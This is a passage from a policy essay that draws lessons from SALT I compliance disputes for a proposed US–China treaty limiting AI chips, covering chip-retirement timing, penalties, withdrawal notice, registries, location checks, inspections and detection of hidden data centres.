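| Timing rule | Computing gained or lost by Country A during the exchange |
|---|---|
| 120-day grace period, old chips run to the last day | +1.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
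| 120-day grace period, old chips retired at a steady rate | +9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| All old chips shredded first | −7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Ten batches, each shredded first | −7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Old chips switched off and sealed first, shredded within 120 days | close to zero |

These figures leave out the time inspectors need to issue certificates. Country A would lose another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for each day a batch waits. Stages also suit some clusters badly. An owner that bought 200,000 B200s for one large training run gets little from the first 20,000, although it could use them to serve customers in the meantime.

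The last row of the table sets separate deadlines for shutting down the old servers and destroying their chips. Inspectors would seal the old servers, confirm from the power meters that they were off, and let the new cluster start the same day. The owner would then have four months to shred the sealed chips. Sealed storage is too easy to reverse to count as permanent retirement, but it works much better as a temporary measure for a few months. An owner who missed the shredding deadline would gain no computing power as long as the seals held, so a delay like the one in 1976 really would be procedural.

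This works well with batches. Sealing 108,000 servers takes time, and if Country A did it in ten steps, neither side would risk much in any one step.

### What to do about a late party

The American remedy in 1976 was to delay the next Soviet submarines until Moscow had finished dismantling the old launchers. It did not require a finding of bad faith, and it ended automatically when the work was done. It also affected submarines that Moscow wanted. Between June and October 1976, five more, with 72 launchers in total, began sea trials or were about to, and a longer delay would have kept them in port.

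The same remedy would suit chips, and the batches would make it automatic, because an owner that had not removed the old chips for one batch could not switch on the next batch of new ones. But the remedy would have little effect on the last batch, because an owner that already has all the chips it wants for the year loses little by being late. To address this, the parties could make the final batch the largest or hold back some of the credit until the last old chip is gone.

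Delaying a late party's future clusters also does nothing about the computing it has already done. A rule requiring it to switch off chips afterward could make up for that computing. If Country A ran all its old chips for 30 days past the deadline, it would gain about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which it could make up for by switching off equal capacity for the next 30 days. Requiring two days off for each day late would leave it worse off than if it had met the deadline. Such a rule would restore the total amount of computing, but the party would keep any model it had trained while late.

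Speed matters as well. In 1976, about five weeks passed between the deadline and the Soviet admission. With chips, the overlap would have allowed more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP of computation by then. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and 5 days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the complaint is justified, the treaty's Executive Council can demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, needs consensus even to order a special inspection, so a late party on the Council could block one aimed at itself. Penalties for simple lateness should therefore apply automatically, without a vote.

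A stronger remedy is to withhold new chips. A few companies make nearly all of them, so the governments that host those companies could quickly stop deliveries to a late country. This would hurt China much more than the United States, since China would depend on American designers for most of its new capacity. China might not sign an agreement that gave the United States this power and gave China none in return. A fairer version would send all new chips, whoever bought them, to a warehouse controlled by the treaty's technical body, which would release chips as owners handed in their retirement certificates. Neither government would then have to decide to punish the other.

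Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest remedies that act on the chips directly. An authority could revoke a licence that a chip needs to keep running, or chips could deactivate themselves once they passed a limit. These remedies would be fast and precise, but they depend on secure controls that today's chips do not have. Al Ramiah and colleagues also list trade restrictions, which governments can already impose. Such restrictions are slow and affect many people who have nothing to do with the delay, so they make more sense against a government that refuses to retire its chips than against one that is six weeks behind.

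### Penalties on private owners

In 1976 the party that was late also owned the launchers. With chips, the owner would usually be a company, which would compare the penalty for being late with what the old chips earn.

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 455,000 H100-equivalents that Country A should have retired bring in about $22 million a day, or $2.6 billion over 120 days. A fine of a few million dollars would be a cheap way to delay. To deter delay, the fine would have to grow each day and exceed the rental income, probably by a wide margin, because a company close to finishing an important model may value the computing far above the market price.

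Fines also work badly on a company that expects its government to forgive them, and a government that wants the model too has little reason to collect. The other side should therefore hold the state responsible for the delay, whatever the state does to the company. Country A would lose its next batch even if a single cloud provider caused the delay, which would give its other companies a reason to press that provider to finish.

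### Leaving the agreement

A party that objects to a penalty can also withdraw. The 1972 agreement allowed withdrawal on six months' notice if a country decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how such agreements might end, found that START I also required six months' notice and New START required three.

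Proposals for AI differ on how much notice a member should give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months. His main worry is that a country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members with a four-month notice period could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI, he would not include a right to withdraw.

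Scher and colleagues worry more about a country that withdraws from the agreement. Their draft requires it to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, to send its large chip clusters out of its territory or permanently disable them. Complying would remove the point of leaving, but a government that has decided to withdraw may not spend its last year dismantling its own data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme under sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China each shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

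The notice period for withdrawal should at least cover the four to six months that the other side would need to make and install new chips. If Country A could leave after four months and unseal 866,000 old chips the next day, the other side might not yet have its first additional chips running. Six months would be safer, and the offset rule should stay in full force until the last day. Country A could not unseal chips that had already been shredded, which is another reason to keep the sealed stage short.

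### What a government must be able to compel

The Soviet government could order its own rocket forces to blow up a silo. To keep an agreement on chips, a government would need power over property that belongs to companies, their lenders and their customers. Little has been written about this. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, limit their comparison to technical feasibility and set aside legal and commercial obstacles.

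At a minimum, the government would need the legal power to do five things:

- make every owner declare its chips and report new deliveries
- forbid an owner to switch on a new cluster without a certificate
- order an owner to switch off and surrender particular chips by a fixed date
- admit foreign inspectors to private buildings
- enforce all of this against companies that own chips through subsidiaries or rent them from abroad

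Some of these powers have precedents. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present. A rule against switching on a cluster without a certificate would work much like the slaughterhouse rule.

Taking the old chips would be harder. In the United States, the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Country A's H100s alone might sell for $4 billion on the used market. A company that retires chips in exchange for permission to install better ones has probably accepted the loss, but it might change its mind and sue once the new cluster is running. A court order that let it keep its old chips for 30 days while a judge considered the case could allow several large training runs.

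The law could prevent much of this by making owners give up their rights in advance. Before a company received permission to switch on new chips, it would transfer ownership of the old ones to the government or the treaty's technical body. Any bank that had lent money against the old chips would have to consent in writing, and any customer renting them would have to be notified. If the company then missed the deadline, officials could collect the old chips because the company would no longer own them.

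## Checking the declared count and looking for undeclared chips

An owner could surrender its old chips as required and still keep thousands that it never declared. An offset rule therefore needs inspectors to confirm that the declared chips are where the owner says they are, and someone to search for undeclared ones. SALT I did not need inspectors because satellites could observe the launchers it limited.

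### Why satellites could count launchers

An ICBM silo was a concrete shaft surrounded by roads, fences and support buildings. It took many months to build and could not move. If cloud hid a site from a satellite in March, the silo would still be there to photograph in May. Submarines could move, but each took years to build in a shipyard that satellites could watch.

Using satellites also avoided an argument about access. Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that Moscow treated secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving up any significant part of it. He said that improvements in American monitoring had made both SALT agreements possible.

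This approach worked less well for launchers that could drive away between satellite passes. The United States wanted the *Interim Agreement* to ban mobile land-based ICBM launchers, but withdrew the proposal on 20 May 1972 to conclude the agreement. It stated instead that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. AI chips raise the same difficulty because they can also be moved.

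A clear photograph did not always show what an object was for. The United States found that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of a different design at several launch sites. If the silos were for ICBMs, building them would have violated Article I. The Soviet side said they were hardened launch-control posts. American officials discussed the silos with Soviet officials in 1975 and 1976, gathered more intelligence, and closed the matter in early 1977 after concluding that the explanation was true.

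Article V protected this way of checking. Each party would use its own national technical means, would not interfere with the other's, and would not use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. The article did not require either side to change its existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. The American delegation stressed that Article V applied to submarines in port or in the last stages of fitting out.

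Soviet concealment increased substantially in 1974. The United States could still check compliance with the agreement, but officials worried that it would not be able to if the concealment kept spreading. By early 1975 they had concluded that the concealment was no longer expanding.

### The Minuteman shelters and the Soviet net

American crews had put shelters over Minuteman silos since 1962 to keep the weather out while they worked. Until 1972 each shelter covered 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973 the crews switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

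The Soviet Union complained that the shelters could count as deliberate concealment. The United States answered that they were only protection against the weather. The exemption for existing practices was a reasonable defence of the small shelters, but a weaker defence of the shelters about four times as large that the United States had introduced after signing.

In early 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half, but they were still about twice as large as the biggest ones from before the agreement. The Soviets said the shelters continued to block their view, and in November 1978 added that they made it harder to distinguish Minuteman II launchers from those for the multiple-warhead Minuteman III. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides agreed in SALT II not to put shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification. Of the Soviets'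 compliance complaints, Graybeal considered only the one about shelters legitimate.

The other dispute concerned a large net that the Soviet Union put over a silo at a test range in early 1977 while converting the launcher. The United States objected that the net could hide an increase in the silo's dimensions beyond the agreed limit. The Soviet Union replied that the agreement did not apply to this work, but it later removed the net.

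Each government took its cover down while insisting that it had broken no rule. The shelter dispute took years to settle, but the delay did limited damage because the silo could not be moved, and a satellite could photograph the site again once the shelter was gone.

Chips are kept indoors, so a ban on covers would make no sense. A chip version of Article V would have to ban other kinds of concealment, such as moving chips without notice, tampering with seals, or disguising a site's cooling equipment. Its drafters should also be cautious about exempting current practices. Data centre companies already keep much about their equipment and customers secret for commercial reasons, and exempting that secrecy could leave little for the rule to prohibit.

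### Production records

Satellites cannot count chips inside a building, so inspectors would do better to start at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that very few companies can make the main parts of a leading AI chip.

| What a leading AI chip needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands) |
| The processor itself | TSMC (Taiwan), for almost all of the most advanced ones |
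| High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | mainly TSMC |

With so few suppliers, inspectors could compare one company's records with another's. A B200 carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 200,000 of them need 1.6 million stacks. Suppose a packaging plant reports 200,000 finished B200s, but the memory companies report sending it 1.76 million stacks for those chips. The extra 160,000 stacks would be enough for 20,000 more chips. Every plant spoils some parts, so a small diversion could pass as waste unless inspectors also counted the rejects. Hiding a large diversion would require falsifying records at two or more companies, probably in different countries.

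Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. They expect it to be sufficient with today's supply chain, because governments could halt production if tracking failed. They also think a factory for leading chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. If dangerous training runs come to need fewer or weaker chips, a secret factory will become more feasible.

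China would find these records harder to trust than the United States would, because most of the companies are in countries that cooperate with Washington. China would have to rely on their reports or send its own inspectors. Inspecting TSMC would be especially awkward, because Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would object to any arrangement that treated the island as a separate party.

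The United States would have the opposite problem with chips made in China. Unrecorded chips could matter even though Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Suppose Nvidia added 20 million H100-equivalents that year, about two-thirds of what the recent growth of the world's stock implies. Four per cent of that would be 800,000. If a tenth of that output left the factory without a record, China would gain 80,000 H100-equivalents outside the count, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days.

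Chinese factories would therefore need inspectors too. American policy in late 2026 aimed to restrict those factories rather than monitor them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Such restrictions may keep Chinese output low, which would leave fewer chips unaccounted for. But they also give China more reason to build its own supply chain, whose records no foreign company would hold.

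### Registries and location checks

Once a chip leaves the factory, a registry would have to record who owns it and where it is. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because several data centres can work together as one. The registry would begin with a declaration of existing chips, and manufacturers would add each new one.

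Proposals for enforcing American export controls already include parts of such a register. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggests that exporters and owners notify the US government whenever a controlled AI chip is exported or changes hands. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends combining a central registry with software that checks a chip's location by measuring communication delay.

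The delay check works by sending a chip a message and timing its reply. The chip signs the reply with its private key. Signals travel at a known maximum speed, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby:

*greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives one millisecond after a server sends its message, the chip is within about 100 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless another machine has a copy of the key. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

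CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that this kind of check would work best if physical inspections followed up leads. CSET recommends that a single body know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and that a certified third party run the servers. The cost would be feasible but not trivial. CSET warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

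CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is often enough to tell which country a chip is in, which is what export controls require, but it could not show whether an H100 was in its declared data hall or in a warehouse across town.

A location check also works only if the chip is switched on and connected. If a chip stops responding, it may have failed, or its owner may have unplugged it, sold it or moved it to a secret site. The people running the register would have to treat any unexplained loss of contact as a reason to inspect.

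Under an offset rule, inspectors could use these checks to identify exchanges to investigate. If a chip responds to a check after inspectors have certified its destruction, either the certificate is false or someone has copied the chip's key.

### Law and products in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require American chip exports to carry some means of detecting diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and allows several methods, including periodic on-site audits, so it would not necessarily require location checks.

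Faisal reported that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put this bill in the defence package, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the package.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

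Nvidia has since provided some evidence that he was right. On 30 November it said it would require "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they operate outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the software is free and that Nvidia presented the requirement as a measure against smuggling. The software uses server data and signal delay to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

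This is a small start towards a global register. Even if all 100,000 chips were B200s, they would be about half a per cent of the world's estimated computing power at the end of 2026. The Chip Security Act would cover more chips, but only those that go abroad, and about 72 per cent of AI computing power is in the United States. An agreement with China would have to track the chips in the United States too, and China would hardly accept software that only an American company and the US government control.

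### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors could start work before anyone solved these technical problems. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Without the cameras, a count is much less useful, since the chips could be moved the next day.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose Country A declares its 1.6 million H100s and A100s but has moved 10,000 of them (0.625 per cent) to a secret site. Under the sampling formula used for retired chips, inspectors who looked for about 480 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If each check took 15 minutes, one team could finish in 15 days, not counting travel.

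They would also have to pick racks at random and check that every chip in them was on the list. Looking for listed chips on the floor can show that chips have left, but it can't find unregistered chips that an owner has mixed with declared ones.

Both tests fail if the owner has time to prepare. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act because "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. A container can hold about 1,600 H100s in their servers, so an owner with two sites in one city might also show inspectors the same chips twice. To prevent this, inspectors could visit nearby sites on the same day and ban transfers until they had compared the serial numbers.

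Sampling, however careful, can only check the places that inspectors enter, so neither sample can include a chip that was never registered and sits in an undeclared building.

### How small a secret site could be

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find a data centre with more than about 10 megawatts of power, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide it. They are much less reliable at finding smaller ones.

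Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre. A site of 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. A site of 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled equipment like that on a hotel or supermarket. A site of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with outdoor units that resemble ordinary air conditioning.

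The 10-megawatt figure is based on one test of a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built to classify data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total number of sites tested.

Four misses are too few to locate the detection limit precisely. The largest missed site had only 3.2 megawatts, and the test included no sites between that and 10 megawatts, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources, but the test did not involve a government trying to hide a site.

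A site at the 10-megawatt limit could still do a great deal of training if it had enough time. With 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their rated speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take:

*10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 25.3 million seconds, or about 293 days*

| Chips at the site | Power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |
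| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |

Intelligence agencies would have most of a year to find a training run of 10^26 FLOP at a site this small. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold Anthropic has recommended for regulation, could finish in a month. A site of 100 H100s that looks like any other container could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit proposed by MIRI.

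The limit also becomes less useful with each generation of chips, because satellites detect signs of power and heat rather than computing, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Ten megawatts of B200s provide about 16,000 H100-equivalents, which would cut the 293 days to about six months. If a treaty set its search target in H100-equivalents, the parties would have to convert it to megawatts again each time chips became more efficient.

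Electricity records can narrow the search if the power company cooperates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check one by one. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily at that scale. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, along with millions of other businesses with similar demand. A government could also keep a site off the grid, so these records are least useful for finding sites run by governments, which have the most resources.

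Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A site of 100,000 could finish the 10^26 run in 29 days.

### Where undeclared chips could come from

Chips made before tracking began are the largest source of uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's count, on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents could complete 34 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 100 days.

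If the register captured every new chip, the number of untraced chips would not grow, and inspectors would mainly need to search for them when the agreement began. In a growing market, those chips would soon become a small share of the total. An offset rule would prevent this by holding the declared stock steady, so the hidden chips would matter less only as they failed or became outdated. Even if 9 per cent failed each year, about 750,000 of the original million would still work after three years.

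Smuggling makes the starting count even less certain. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including through universities and shipments via Southeast Asia. Faisal reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators in December that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. CSET says the exact volume is unknown.

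A single smuggling case can be large enough to matter. The Heritage Foundation's opinion piece *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites $2.5 billion in sales of smuggled chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that would buy roughly 80,000 chips, enough for eight sites at the limit of easy satellite detection. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the US agency responsible for stopping such shipments has very few resources.

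Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners would declare them under an amnesty. A chip that disappears after it is registered is also less of a problem, because inspectors would know its number and last owner. The difficult cases are chips that were never registered.

A government could also divide training among several small sites. Scher and Thiergart use groups of about 5,000 chips as an example and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Six such groups would have about 30,000 chips, enough in principle for a 10^26 run in 100 days. Communication between the sites would waste some of their computing capacity, though probably less as training methods improve.

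Spreading chips across several sites also has risks for the cheater. More sites need more buildings, shipments and staff, and the discovery of one could expose the others. If each of six sites had an independent 20 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one would be found is 74 per cent. The 20 per cent is only an example, and the chances might not be independent, because one well-run security service might protect all six sites.

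### Can people find what satellites miss?

Baker and colleagues are optimistic that states could eventually verify rules on large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for months. They describe six ways to check, which are largely independent, so if one failed, another might still expose a violation. Three rely on features in chips or on devices attached to them, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement.

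Finding undeclared sites would depend mostly on people, since nobody can attach a monitoring device to a chip they have not found. A secret cluster needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need little new technology. But Baker and colleagues admit that it is unclear how effective these methods are, because that depends on how many people know about the cluster and how loyal they are. A small team in a country that punishes leaks severely would be hard to detect this way.

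Scher and Thiergart think many AI agreements could probably be verified even if governments need verification very soon. Their case depends on strong political will, because they expect physical access to substitute for technology that is not ready. Most of the methods they examine would need years of research before they could be used. They also assume that governments take part in the monitoring, and a government that wanted to hide chips could restrict inspectors to the sites it had declared.

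Koopmanschap and Barten share some of this confidence about chips inside the system, but they think the search for hidden chips will fail first as smaller amounts of computing become dangerous. Their view seems more persuasive for training runs. Better factory records would prevent new gaps, but would do little to help find a site full of chips made before the agreement.

Uncertainty about detection could still deter cheating. Graybeal thought Soviet doubts about what American intelligence could see were among the best deterrents to cheating on launchers, since the risk of discovery was never zero. Cheating also had drawbacks, such as delays and weapons that were less reliable because crews could not test them properly. A secret cluster would also face delays, but engineers could test it indoors as much as they liked.

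### Which errors an offset rule can tolerate

How much an undetected chip matters depends on what the parties want the offset rule to achieve. The table shows four errors in Country A's count. The last column assumes all the uncounted chips could work together.

| Error | Uncounted H100-equivalents | Addition to Country A's stock | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission of 0.5% of capacity | 6,000 | 0.5% | 16 months |
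| One secret site at the satellite limit | 10,000 | 0.8% | 293 days |
| A large reserve of old chips | 100,000 | 8.4% | 29 days |
| One-tenth of retired capacity survives in each of five yearly exchanges | 227,500 | 19% | 13 days |

If the aim is to limit the total stock, the rule can tolerate the first two errors. An extra 0.8 per cent equals about three days' growth in the world's stock at its recent rate. Chips omitted by accident are also likely to be scattered among many owners with no plan to use them together. Even the reserve of 100,000 chips would raise Country A's total only once, by about a month's growth.

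Errors that recur with each exchange are much more damaging. If a tenth of the capacity that Country A claims to retire survives each year, its declared total stays constant while its real total keeps rising. Unrecorded production would have the same effect. Inspectors also have the best chance of catching these errors, because the chips pass through a factory or a shredder where their serial numbers can be checked. A negotiator with limited money for inspections should probably spend it on those checks before a wider search for small sites.

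Even a very accurate count could miss enough chips for one dangerous training run. A 10^26 FLOP run could be finished in 100 days with 29,000 H100s, only about 0.08 per cent of the estimated American total at the end of 2026. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the country's capacity.
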